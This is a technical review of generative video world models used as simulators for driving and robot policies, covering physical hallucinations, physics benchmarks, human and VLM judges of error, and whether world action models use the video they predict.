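Randomly chosen drives account for 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The generated data added 0.032 to the score and removed the remaining collisions, of which there may have been very few. The study describes 53 test events with two runs each, yet the percentages in the table fit about 18 cases, since 11.1% is 2 in 18 and 5.6% is 1 in 18. If so, the generated data eliminated two collisions, which could be chance, and a policy with no collisions in 18 cases could still have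 a true collision rate of up to 15%.

The comparison with real side views is more encouraging, because the generated views did nearly as well. They were not accurate copies, with a typical pixel error of 22–26% of the full brightness range on unfamiliar scenes. But they were consistent with one another. About 82% of the points matched between two generated views fitted the geometry of the cameras, compared with 19% for the best rival method. For this policy, a consistent surrounding scene may have mattered more than whether the houses and trees matched the real ones.

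Adding rare events from a second source, Waymo footage, had mixed effects. The score for unusual vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699, and collisions reappeared in those scenes. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to a difference in content, since the NVIDIA data had 62 examples of people directing traffic by hand and the Waymo data had none.

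### Hazards absent from the training data

Seo and colleagues also ran StressDream on the original Vista, before training it on crashes. Even when the search pushed toward a collision, the original model's clips matched the request less well than random clips from the retrained model. In one example, the other car vanished just before impact. Searching the noise can only bring out rare events that the model has learned. Seo and colleagues therefore define a plausible outcome as one the model supports, and they caution that it may be physically wrong.

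Genie 3 learned from a far broader collection of video, so the Waymo World Model has a better chance with an elephant. Many videos show how elephants look and walk, but far fewer show one encountering a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, so the model has to combine what it learned from different kinds of footage. It may get the elephant's appearance right but be wrong about how quickly the animal turns or what happens if the car hits it. Another of Waymo's clips shows a tumbleweed the size of a car. Whether hitting it would be harmless depends on its weight and stiffness, which viewers can't judge from the picture.

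Such clips are therefore better evidence of whether a policy notices an unfamiliar object and brakes than of what would happen if it didn't. A developer could test whether the generated movement is realistic by removing one kind of recorded event, such as cargo falling from a truck, from the training data. The developer could then have the model generate that event from the opening frames of the withheld recordings, and compare where and when the cargo lands with what really happened.

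## Physical errors in generated video

In a generated clip of cargo falling from a truck, a crate might vanish before it lands, bounce before it touches the road, or fall at the wrong speed. These are hallucinations, generated content that looks plausible but departs from how the real environment would behave. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) separates perceptual hallucinations, such as blurred textures, from dynamical ones, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. The paper calls perceptual hallucinations merely aesthetic, but a blurred handle may change how a policy acts. Dynamical errors do more harm because they change what the agent appears to have achieved.

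### How each kind of error misleads

*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists objects that appear, disappear or deform among the typical hallucinations of video models. If a box in the robot's path vanishes, a policy that would have hit it looks safe. If a second cup appears on the shelf while the original is still on the table, the policy may get credit for moving the cup. The robot can also change. In one set of 761 generated clips, 95 showed a different robot arm or a human hand doing the task, and success in such a clip is not evidence of how the robot under test would perform.

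Contact errors can make a policy look better or worse than it is. A badly aimed grasp looks good if the cup slides into the gripper before the fingers reach it, and a good grasp fails if the fingers pass through the handle. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks five physical laws, including that objects don't move without an external force and don't pass through each other. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) shows a generated plan in which the agent passes through a T-shaped block. In a second plan the agent jumps to the goal, and in a third it appears in two places at once. A method for turning such videos into workable actions failed in all three cases.

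Wrong motion is harder to notice. A braking car looks natural whether it slows by 6 or 8 metres per second every second. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes for an obstacle 16 metres ahead. If the video shows it slowing at the higher rate, it stops after 14 metres. If the real car can slow only at the lower rate, it needs almost 19 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at nearly 6 metres per second.

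When a model ignores an action, the video it generates may still obey physical laws. For example, a policy might open the gripper too early, but the video shows the mug arriving safely on the shelf. A tester comparing ten policies in such a model would see similar videos and might conclude that the policies were equally good. Yang and colleagues point out that measures of visual quality can't distinguish a model that ignores actions from one that follows them.

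### Comparison with a real continuation

One way to measure physical errors is to film an experiment, give a generator the opening, and compare its continuation with the rest of the film. The Physics-IQ benchmark does this with 66 experiments involving solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. It includes two takes of each experiment, both filmed from three angles. The generator receives a frame and a text description of the set-up, and has to produce the next five seconds.

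Software marks the pixels that change from frame to frame, then measures how well the generated movement overlaps the real movement in three ways: by place, by place and time, and by place and amount. A fourth measure is the mean squared difference between the pixels. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, combine them into a score for each clip:

score = ¼ · (A/A₀ + B/B₀ + C/C₀ + E₀/E), with each ratio capped at 1

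A, B and C are the three overlaps between the generated clip and the first real take, and E is the pixel error. The versions marked with a zero compare the two real takes. If the generated movement overlaps the real movement by 0.3 and the two real takes overlap by 0.6, their ratio is 0.5. A second real take would score 100%, so a generated clip loses no points for variation that also occurs when people repeat the experiment.

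Rädsch and colleagues produced this version after auditing the original benchmark. They found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test clips and irrelevant movement in 59 of the real recordings. One description of a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck, for example, did not indicate the ball's speed. On the corrected version, six generators scored between 25.3% and 34.8%, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third.

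The score still depends on more than physics, including how much the camera moves. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 15.7% with the original descriptions and 26.5% with the improved ones, largely because it moved the camera less with the improved ones. The 15.7% score dates from April 2026, and a single run in October 2025 had scored 40.6% with the same descriptions. A result for a generator hosted by another company may not hold for the version running six months later, so anyone who relies on one needs to repeat such tests.

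A real recording also shows only one of the futures that could have followed. A pencil balanced on its tip may fall left or right, but if it fell left in both takes, a physically plausible clip of it falling right would score badly.

### Two objects under one law

*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a matching recording by comparing two objects in the same generated clip. A viewer usually doesn't know the frame rate, the size of the objects or their distance from the camera, so can't calculate an acceleration in metres per second squared. But if both objects obey the same law, their movements must be related in a way that doesn't depend on any of these.

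For two balls dropped from rest, the height h of the fall is proportional to the square of the time t it takes, so h/t² should be the same for both. Calling this quantity F, the score is

score = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

Suppose one ball falls 400 pixels in 20 frames and the other falls 100 pixels in 14 frames. Then F₁ = 400/20² = 1.00 and F₂ = 100/14² ≈ 0.51, which gives a score of 1 − 0.49/1.51, or about 0.68. At the first ball's acceleration, the second ball should have landed after 10 frames. Either fall would look normal on its own. Playing the clip at half speed doubles both times and divides both values of F by four, so the score stays the same.

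The method misses any error that affects both objects equally. If both balls fell under half of Earth's gravity, the score would be a perfect 1, but a robot trying to catch one would have 41% more time than in reality.

The full benchmark has 529 scenes and covers eight kinds of motion, including pendulums, springs and rolling cylinders. Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave six generators the first frame of each scene and a text prompt. All six score around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality, but their averages on Principia ranged from 0.148 to 0.419:

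| Generator | Gravity | Friction | Momentum | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, 14 billion parameters | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.295 | 0.852 | 0.054 | 0.409 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.524 | 0.387 | 0.000 | 0.379 |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | 0.220 | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14 billion | 0.365 | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.148 |

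The six generators score nearly the same on VBench, while the best Principia average is nearly three times the worst. This contrast is more telling than a score of 0.8 on one scale and 0.4 on the other, which doesn't by itself show a gap because the scales measure different things.

The lowest scores probably come partly from cruder failures than getting a physical law slightly wrong. In the friction test, two blocks of different mass should reach the bottom of a ramp together. The smallest Cosmos model averaged 0.078. In a single clip, that score would mean one block took about 25 times as long as the other, so the average more likely includes many clips that scored zero, perhaps because a block never reached the bottom. The momentum score is the share of scenes in which the correct block travels farther. Guessing would be right about half the time, so scores near zero suggest a more basic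 failure, such as blocks that hardly moved.

### Tracking contact, surfaces and shape

A robot handling a cup is quite different from a falling ball or a sliding block. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) checks robot videos for five faults by outlining the objects, tracking points on them and estimating their 3D positions.

To check contact, the software finds when an object starts to move and looks for a plausible touch shortly before. A gripper can overlap an object in the image without touching it, so a vision-language model examines close-ups of the frames most likely to show contact. To check for penetration, the software reconstructs the surfaces and selects frames where one object may have passed through another, and the vision-language model checks only those.

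A robot's joints turn, but the rigid links between them should not bend. To test this, the software finds the rotation R and shift T that best explain how a whole link has moved, then measures how far each tracked point is from where it should be:

bending = ‖R·x₀ + T − xₜ‖ / L

Here x₀ is the point's original position, xₜ is its position at time t, and L is the length of the link. The value stays close to zero when the joint turns normally. If a point on a 30-centimetre link is 3 centimetres out of place, the value is 0.1.

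Human annotators labelled the 761 clips, which came from three models built for robotics and two general video generators. This table gives the percentage of clips in which they found each fault:

| Generator | Movement without contact | Objects appearing or vanishing | Penetration | Bent robot | Deformed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 |
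| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (general) | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion (general) | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 |

The robotics models did better on every fault except bending, which was the most common fault in all five models. This fault matters for testing because a robot arm that stretches or bends in the video can reach places the real one can't.

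RoboProbe agreed well with the annotators. Averaged over the five faults, it has a 0.894 probability of giving a randomly chosen faulty clip a worse score than a sound one, compared with 0.828 for Gemini 4 Argon working from 16 evenly spaced frames. For penetration, much of RoboProbe's advantage came from geometry. The same Gemini model improved from 0.781 to 0.894 on this fault when it received the frames that the software had picked out.

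RoboProbe is less reliable for measuring how often faults occur. It flagged 8% to 18% of real recordings, depending on the fault. It also reported penetration in 29.7% of Cosmos3 Nano's clips, while annotators found it in 10.5%, so at least 64% of those warnings were false. It is better suited to comparing generators and pointing reviewers to the right moment, since the frame it reports is typically within seven frames of the one a person marked.

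Neither Principia nor RoboProbe would flag a physically correct clip of the wrong action, so testers still have to check separately whether the video shows the action the model was given.

### Copying the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to explain such errors in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained small video models on simple simulated two-dimensional scenes whose physical laws they knew exactly. In one task, a model received three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and had to continue the video. For ball sizes and speeds within the training range, the average velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 introduced by the measuring method. Outside that range, it was 0.427, and using a hundred times more training videos or a larger model did not reliably reduce it.

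Kang and colleagues then trained one model on videos of slow balls and fast balls, with no speeds in between. Given a ball moving at a middle speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down to match the training videos. Another model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball turn round. They concluded that the models were imitating the closest training case and had not learned the general rule.

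Colour had the most influence on which case a model treated as closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. Colour took precedence over shape in all 1,400 tests. A driving model that behaved similarly might show a familiar-looking car approaching at a typical speed even when the opening frames implied an unusual speed.

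More varied training did help with new combinations of familiar things. In a harder set of scenes, each scene contained four of eight object types, which allows 70 combinations. After the largest model trained on 6 combinations, people judged its videos physically implausible for 67% of unseen combinations. After it trained on 60, the figure was 10%. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. A smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations failed 24% of the time, which suggests that model size also mattered.

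These models had at most 456 million parameters and learned only from toy scenes, so the results don't establish how large current generators work. But they show that a model can appear to have learned a physical law when it has learned only cases similar to those in the test.

### Hallucination where data is thin

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested a related idea on a broader range of tasks. They propose that hallucinations concentrate in combinations of situation and action that were rare in training. Their world model has 350 million parameters and learned from 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and Atari games. They kept ten further tasks for testing. They trace hallucinations to three stages:

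- **Encoding and decoding.** The model alters the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Response to actions.** The next latent hardly depends on the action. To find such cases, Hansen and Wang swap actions between examples and check whether the prediction error rises by at least 10%.
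- **Long rollouts.** Impossible events occur as the prediction continues, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. This is more specific than ordinary drift.

They also developed three warning signals that work while the model is running and don't require the true outcome. One decodes a predicted latent ẑ into a picture, encodes the picture again, and measures how much the latent has changed:

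u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

Hansen and Wang use three signals. The first measures the error when the model reconstructs a scene, which tends to be large for scenes unlike anything in training. The second measures how much the model's estimate of the clean frame keeps changing late in denoising. The third measures how much the model's predictions disagree when it generates several from different random noise. Fast movement raises all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of change in the scene.

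Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality on about 9,000 sequences withheld from training, so a tester could use them to decide which rollouts to distrust. Because all three track much the same error, though, a high reading doesn't show which stage failed. Disagreement between predictions can also be correct, as when a mug may or may not be full. And predictions can agree but still be wrong, for example if the model omits a crash from every rollout.

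### Filling the gaps

The 20 tasks with the most footage supplied 26% of the training frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally, the squared error of rollouts fell by roughly 18%. The model's sensitivity to actions changed when they rebalanced the data for the network that predicts the next latent, but hardly changed when they rebalanced it for the encoder and decoder alone. This fits their view that the failures arise at separate stages.

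The researchers collected 50 recordings for each of the ten new tasks and trained the model further on them. In one version, the world model simulated several action sequences and the agent carried out the one with the highest round-trip warning signal, so that the new data came from situations the model handled badly. The table compares this with other ways of collecting data. Rollout quality is measured relative to repeating the last real frame, and a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well an agent did when it planned with the model.

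| Data collected on the new tasks | Rollout quality (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Most of the improvement in the video came from learning what the new tasks look like. Recordings of an agent that did nothing were enough to make the model's video far more accurate, raising rollout quality from −12.5 to +0.7. But the model became less useful for choosing actions, and the task score fell.

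Data selected using the warning signal gave a better task score than data from random actions, and came within about 10% of the scores from expert and human data. However, each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the rise from 0.276 to 0.325 could be chance.

### Data coverage or architecture

Hansen and Wang call hallucination "inherently a data coverage issue". Their experiments show that better coverage helps, but the two trained only one architecture, so they can't rule out that changing the architecture would have helped as much.

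Other work also suggests that training data matters. Xu and colleagues reduced false predictions of success by adding altered demonstrations, without changing the model's architecture or training objective. The improvement partly carried over to two groups of tasks for which they had added no such data. The probability of ranking a success above a failure rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on one group and from 0.47 to 0.59 on the other. On a third group, LIBERO-10, it stayed at chance. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) takes a similar approach, using simulated grasps that vary in position, angle and the moment the gripper closes, so that the training data includes missed contacts and dropped objects.

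There is also evidence that architecture matters, especially where models ignore actions. In the GigaWorld-1 study, changing how the planned movements entered a small model more than doubled the accuracy of the arm's path. Model size has a less consistent effect. In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger Wan model scored twice as high as the smaller one, but the larger Cosmos model improved much less and got worse at three of the eight kinds of motion. Their conclusion that larger networks aren't more physically consistent is too strong for these results.

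There is also a practical limit to how many combinations of objects training data can cover. Choosing four objects from eight gives 70 combinations, but choosing four from a hundred gives 3.9 million, even before varying their positions or speeds. Chen and Zhu therefore argue for building physical constraints into the model. One of their examples, PIN-WM, contains the equations of rigid-body motion, so it has to learn only the physical quantities that go into them. Such a model should work at speeds that were not in its training data, because the equations are the same at every speed.

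But the equations help only where they apply. Mei and colleagues point out that conventional physics engines rely on simplifying assumptions and struggle with soft objects that deform in complicated ways, which is a large part of the appeal of learned video models. Built-in mechanics is probably the better choice for a robot that stacks boxes, but there may be no good substitute for varied recordings if the robot has to fold laundry.

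Some errors would remain even with both remedies. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenes, a ball rolls toward a gap about a pixel wider or narrower than the ball. The model generated a plausible but wrong outcome because the frames didn't contain enough detail to determine whether the ball would fit. Even with perfect equations, predicting the outcome would have required that detail.

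## How well people and automated judges spot errors in generated video

Software can detect a bent robot arm or a ball that falls too slowly, but in many tests a person or a VLM judge still decides what a clip shows, as people did in the Veo study. Such a viewer can make two kinds of error, misses (accepting a faulty clip) and false alarms (flagging a clip without faults).

Suppose a team generates 1,000 clips, 5% of which contain a serious error. A viewer catches 70% of the faulty clips and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

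| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| No serious error | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged clips are faulty, because clips without errors are much more common. Discarding the flagged clips cuts the share of faulty clips from 5% to 1.7%, but 15 faulty clips remain.

The viewer flagged 13% of the clips, which is well above the true error rate. A team that knows the viewer's hit rate H (the share of faulty clips caught) and false-alarm rate F can correct for this:

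error rate = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

The estimated error rate here is (0.13 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 5%. If the false-alarm rate were 12%, the same 130 flags would give an estimate of only 1.7%. The team therefore has to measure the viewer's false-alarm rate carefully by including some real footage among the clips.

### What untrained viewers miss

The difference H − F is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect viewer and 0 for one who flags faulty and fault-free clips equally often. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured it for 16 untrained viewers. The researchers gave five video generators the first frame and a caption from real videos, then showed the viewers an equal mix of real and generated clips, each four to eight seconds long. The viewers judged whether each clip looked physically realistic. The researchers had selected generated clips with clear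 physical errors, so every "realistic" verdict on a generated clip counted as a miss.

Across more than 12,000 judgements, J ranged from 25% to 37% for third-person videos, depending on the generator, and from 48% to 62% for first-person videos of people working in kitchens. The viewer in the example above has a J of 60%, near the top of the first-person range. A viewer with the same false-alarm rate but a J in the third-person range would miss 26 to 33 of the 50 faulty clips instead of 15.

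Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people "reliably" detect these errors, which overstates the third-person results. The test was also easier than ordinary work with a simulator. Its errors were clear, and half the clips were faulty, so viewers may have looked harder than they would if they expected an error in one clip in twenty. The first-person results are more encouraging for robotics, since many robots carry cameras on their heads or wrists. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generators were trained on less first-person footage and handle its camera movement poorly, which makes their errors easier to notice.

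Viewers were best at spotting errors in rigid objects and in things that bend or break. They were worst with light and heat in third-person clips, and with heat, friction, and flowing liquids or grains in first-person clips. Missed friction errors are a problem for robot testing, because friction often determines whether a grasp holds. Viewers also did better with fast events than slow ones, though this may be because the generators made worse errors when things moved quickly.

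Recognising that a video is artificial is a different task from spotting errors in it. Someone watching a simulator already knows that the footage is generated and needs to know whether the events in it could happen, so error rates for recognising fakes don't apply. People told real from generated video correctly 60% of the time in a test by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (*Synthetic Realities*, 2026) and 66% of the time in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026). In a survey for *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 225 people caught 44.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 33.1% of the real clips, which gives a J (the first rate minus the second) of 11%.

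### What experts add

For their second study, Zhang and colleagues recruited 90 people with science or engineering degrees and trained them over six sessions. Two annotators independently examined each generated clip, with slow-motion playback, and a more senior annotator settled any disagreement. The annotators marked when each error occurred to a tenth of a second, assigned it to a category, explained which physical principle it broke and rated its severity from 1 to 5.

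The experts found at least one error in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Many of these errors might not affect a test of an agent. For example, sudden changes in an object's texture or fine detail were among the most common kinds of error from both viewpoints, but they often don't affect whether a robot completes its task. The experts annotated only generated clips, so their false-alarm rate is unknown and the formula above can't be used to correct these percentages.

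The experts' timestamps and explanations are more useful to an engineer than a verdict alone. In one clip, a block of ice sprays water for no visible reason and then grows as it melts. The experts recorded both errors, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked what was wrong, it described a shadow artefact that wasn't there. An automated judge can therefore reject a faulty clip for a reason that would mislead an engineer. It is unclear how often this happens, because Zhang and colleagues compare automated judges with the experts only on hand-picked examples, as Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* points out.

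### Asking a VLM judge the right question

Zhang and colleagues also gave the first study's task to ten VLM judges. The best J was 19% for third-person clips and 10% for first-person clips, well below the human results. Most of the judges' errors were misses. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example, accepted more than 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the faulty first-person ones. Giving it more frames per second didn't help.

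J depends on the cutoff a judge uses to separate acceptable clips from faulty ones. If the judge gives each clip a suspicion score, researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff by using AUC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the cutoff changes. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty clip scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three faulty clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two sound clips score 0.5 and 0.2. The faulty clip scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

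For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUC is (1 + J)/2. The untrained viewers' results therefore correspond to AUCs of 0.62–0.69 for third-person clips and 0.74–0.81 for first-person clips. The best VLM results correspond to 0.60 and 0.55, respectively.

Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, tested ten open-weight VLMs on 439 generated clips of robots that people had rated for plausibility. When they asked directly whether a clip was physically plausible, the average AUC was 0.53. They then asked about specific errors, such as objects that vanish, float, pass through each other or move without contact, and told the models to ignore whether the robot had completed its task. This improved eight of the ten. They also combined the answers with signals from software that tracks movement in the clip. The table shows some of the results for clips whose descriptions matched the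 starting picture:

| Judge | Direct question | Specific errors | Specific errors plus tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Tracking signals alone | – | – | 0.60 |

Tracking helped the weaker judges but not the best ones. Tracking raised the average AUC over all clips from 0.53 to 0.61 with the direct question. The full system, which combines all ten models with the tracking signals, reached 0.72.

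Part of that 0.72 may come from differences between the four generators. On clips whose descriptions stated a property the picture didn't show, scoring each clip by its generator's average rating gave an AUC of 0.72, against 0.71 for the full system. This shortcut doesn't help an engineer who uses a single simulator. When only clips from the same generator were compared, the full system's AUC on this group was 0.67. The human ratings are also uncertain, because one member of the research team rated each clip and nobody checked how often two raters would agree.

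Stronger models do better on well-defined faults, as Gemini 4 Argon did in the RoboProbe tests, so these open-weight judges' scores don't show the best that automated judges can do.

In *PhyMetric*, Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) also argue for specific questions. Three VLM judges, including GPT-5.4, correctly answered 63–75% of questions written for each scene, such as whether a tomato separates after a knife cuts it. When the researchers replaced every question with "Is this video physically plausible?", accuracy fell to 47–49%. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because half the correct answers were yes and half were no. If the researchers kept the same answer key, a judge that gave one consistent verdict on each clip would score about 50% however well it understood the physics. The judges' correlation with human scores is better evidence, and it stayed below 0.3 with both kinds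 of question.

A VLM and a person can also share the work, with the VLM writing questions about a video and the person answering them. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a VLM first writes questions about whether the right objects are present, then whether the right actions occur, and finally whether the physics is correct. If a ball never leaves a gripper, for example, the system marks the questions about its fall as failed without asking them. The VLMs' questions covered at least 95% of what human-written questions covered, but GPT-5.5 answered only 64.6% of the physics questions correctly. The final scores correlated with human ratings at 0.48 when GPT-5.5 answered the questions and at 0.80 when people did, although people answered them for only 30 clips.

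Pothiraj and colleagues found that VLM judges tend to answer yes. In one clip, smoke shoots sideways from burning paper like a flare, but the model described it as rising with a slight drift, as smoke usually does. The researchers suggest that the model relied partly on general knowledge. This could be a serious weakness in a judge of simulated tests, because a judge biased toward seeing grasps succeed may accept generated videos that wrongly show success.

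### Bias in human ratings and a judge trained on them

Since researchers use human ratings to test automated judges, errors in those ratings matter too. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) identify three sources of bias: fatigue, shortcuts such as giving every question the same score, and the order in which people see the clips. To reduce these biases, they gave each of 459 recruits about 13 videos in random order, after a short training exercise and without naming the generators. They kept the ratings of 352 people after removing those whose scores hardly varied, who disagreed strongly with others or whose behaviour suggested they weren't paying attention.

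Even after this filtering, two people comparing the same pair of videos agreed on which was better only 73% of the time (chance would give 50%). But when Lin and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the halves ranked the eight generators almost identically, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.93. A large group can therefore rank generators reliably even though one person's judgment of one clip is uncertain. An engineer deciding whether to believe a particular accident in a rollout has to rely on judgments of that one clip, so it makes sense to have several people watch it.

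Lin and colleagues trained their own judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the ratings of clips from seven generators and tested it on clips from an eighth, Veo 3.1. They measured relative bias, the difference between a judge's average score and the human average, divided by the human average. PhyJudge-9B's bias was 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A low bias doesn't show that the judge can find the faulty clips. If people give two clips scores of 1 and 5 and the judge gives them 5 and 1, both averages are 3 and the bias is zero. The test scenes also weren't new to the judge, because all eight generators worked from the same 250 prompts. PhyJudge-9B is a reasonable choice for comparing generators on scenes like these, but a team planning to screen rollouts with it should first measure the judge's misses and false alarms on the team's own footage.

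Automated judges can give very low scores to clips that people rate highly. In one Veo clip, a teapot turns in front of a mirror. People gave the reflection an average of 4.7 out of 5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, with the explanation that the spout pointed the wrong way. A team that discarded every clip this judge rejected would lose good tests along with bad ones.

### Plausible events that would not have happened

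A viewer can tell from the frames alone that a video of a cup passing through a table is wrong, because no real scene could look like that. But a clip can show something possible and still be inaccurate. For example, an opaque mug might tip without spilling when the real one is full. Milkey and colleagues tested this using pairs of prompts with the same starting picture and task. In one pair, the second description added that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. All four generators produced plausible pours that did not reflect the thickness.

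The raters judged 47 of the 119 clips with a hidden property to be plausible, but 34 of those 47 failed to show the property. One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34. The robot in MAGI's clips often hardly moved, so some of them may have contained no action that could reveal the property. Without MAGI, 13 of the 26 clips judged plausible failed to show the property.

If a clip looks right for tea and is wrong only because the pot holds molasses, a viewer who doesn't know what is in the pot will flag it equally often whichever liquid it holds, even with better eyesight or more training in physics. J is then 0 and AUC is 0.5 for any such viewer, human or automated. Suppose 30 of the 50 faulty clips in the first example are of this kind. The viewer still catches 14 of the 20 impossible events, but flags only 3 of the other 30, the same rate as for correct clips. The viewer therefore misses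 33 faulty clips instead of 15.

A judge needs information from outside the clip to catch these errors. For *PhysInOne* (2026), 34 people watched a reference video before ranking the generated versions. Lin and colleagues added the expected outcome to their prompts and left out scenes such as a javelin throw, where the picture doesn't show how hard the athlete throws. In a robot test, this information could be the object's measured weight, the commands sent to the arm or a recording of the same trial on a real robot.

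VLM judges may not make good use of information about what a clip should show. Milkey and colleagues told their ten models the hidden property and the expected outcome, then asked whether each clip showed that outcome. The average AUC was 0.57. Their full system reached 0.71, but scoring each clip by its generator's average gave 0.68, so the system may have learned little about whether an individual clip showed the expected outcome.

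## Whether an agent acts on the future it displays

A robot's screen might show its gripper lifting a mug by the handle two seconds before the robot does it. The policy may have derived the movement from the video or chosen it without using the video. An accurate prediction is enough for someone who only wants to stop the robot before it breaks the mug. An engineer who wants to correct a fault also needs to know whether the video influenced the action, because improving a video the policy doesn't use won't change what the robot does.

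### Four ways to connect video and action

In this table, o is the current observation, v is the predicted video and a is the action.

| Arrangement | Causal path | Effect of deleting the video |
|---|---|---|
| External simulator | o → policy → a → simulator → v → policy's next input | The simulated test stops, but the policy works as before on a real robot |
| Latent planner with an added decoder | o → predicted latents → a, with a side branch from the latents to v | None |
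| WAM that derives actions from video | o → v → a | The policy can't choose an action |
| WAM that produces video and actions side by side | o → shared network → v and a, sometimes with a link from v to a | Depends on whether the link exists |

An external simulator shows what a policy does but not why. A latent planner such as LePlanner would choose the same actions without its decoder, but its controller couldn't improve the plan without the predicted latents. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) argues that robots don't have to render future video, but that a prediction is useful only if it constrains the action.

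A world action model (WAM) is a robot policy that learns to predict both future video and the actions to take. In one design, a video model first generates a future in which the robot does the task, and an inverse dynamics model then estimates the actions that would produce the movement in the video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) calls this "imagine-then-execute". The video model can learn from ordinary footage, and only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings with robot commands. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) calls an inverse dynamics model faithful if carrying out its actions reproduces the predicted video. Its experiments indicate that simple inverse dynamics models may be unfaithful when training data is scarce or the robot has many joints.

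Such a WAM can't move the robot without its predicted video, but it may use the video's latents rather than the decoded frames. In *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (2026), the robot's motion is computed directly from the predicted latents. In a task to put a chicken wing on a plate, the decoded video showed the wing becoming distorted as the gripper closed, yet the robot grasped the real wing as predicted. A viewer judging by the decoded video might well have expected the grasp to fail. An alternative that used decoded frames estimated motion more accurately on recorded videos, but the robot performed better with the latent version.

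When a WAM produces video and actions together, the network handles both as tokens, which are small blocks of numbers. A setting called the attention mask determines which tokens can use information from which others. If the action tokens can use information from the video tokens, a change in the predicted video can change the action. If the mask blocks that access, the video and actions may still agree because they start from the same observation and share much of the network.

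Statistics on the paired outputs can't show which of these is the case. The joint probability of a video and an action can always be written in two ways:

p(v, a | o) = p(v | o) · p(a | o, v) = p(a | o) · p(v | o, a)

The middle and last expressions both hold for any joint distribution, so neither shows which step a policy takes first, even though the middle one looks like a policy that generates the video first and the last looks like one that chooses the action first. To find out, engineers have to examine the connections or alter the video.

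### Dropping the prediction at run time

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a world action model (WAM) that predicts video only during training. An attention mask keeps its action tokens from using the future frames, and the software omits those frames at run time. A 5-billion-parameter video network processes the current frame once, and a 1-billion-parameter action network uses the resulting features to produce the next 32 actions. Learning to predict video may improve those features, but the running policy generates no future frames to display.

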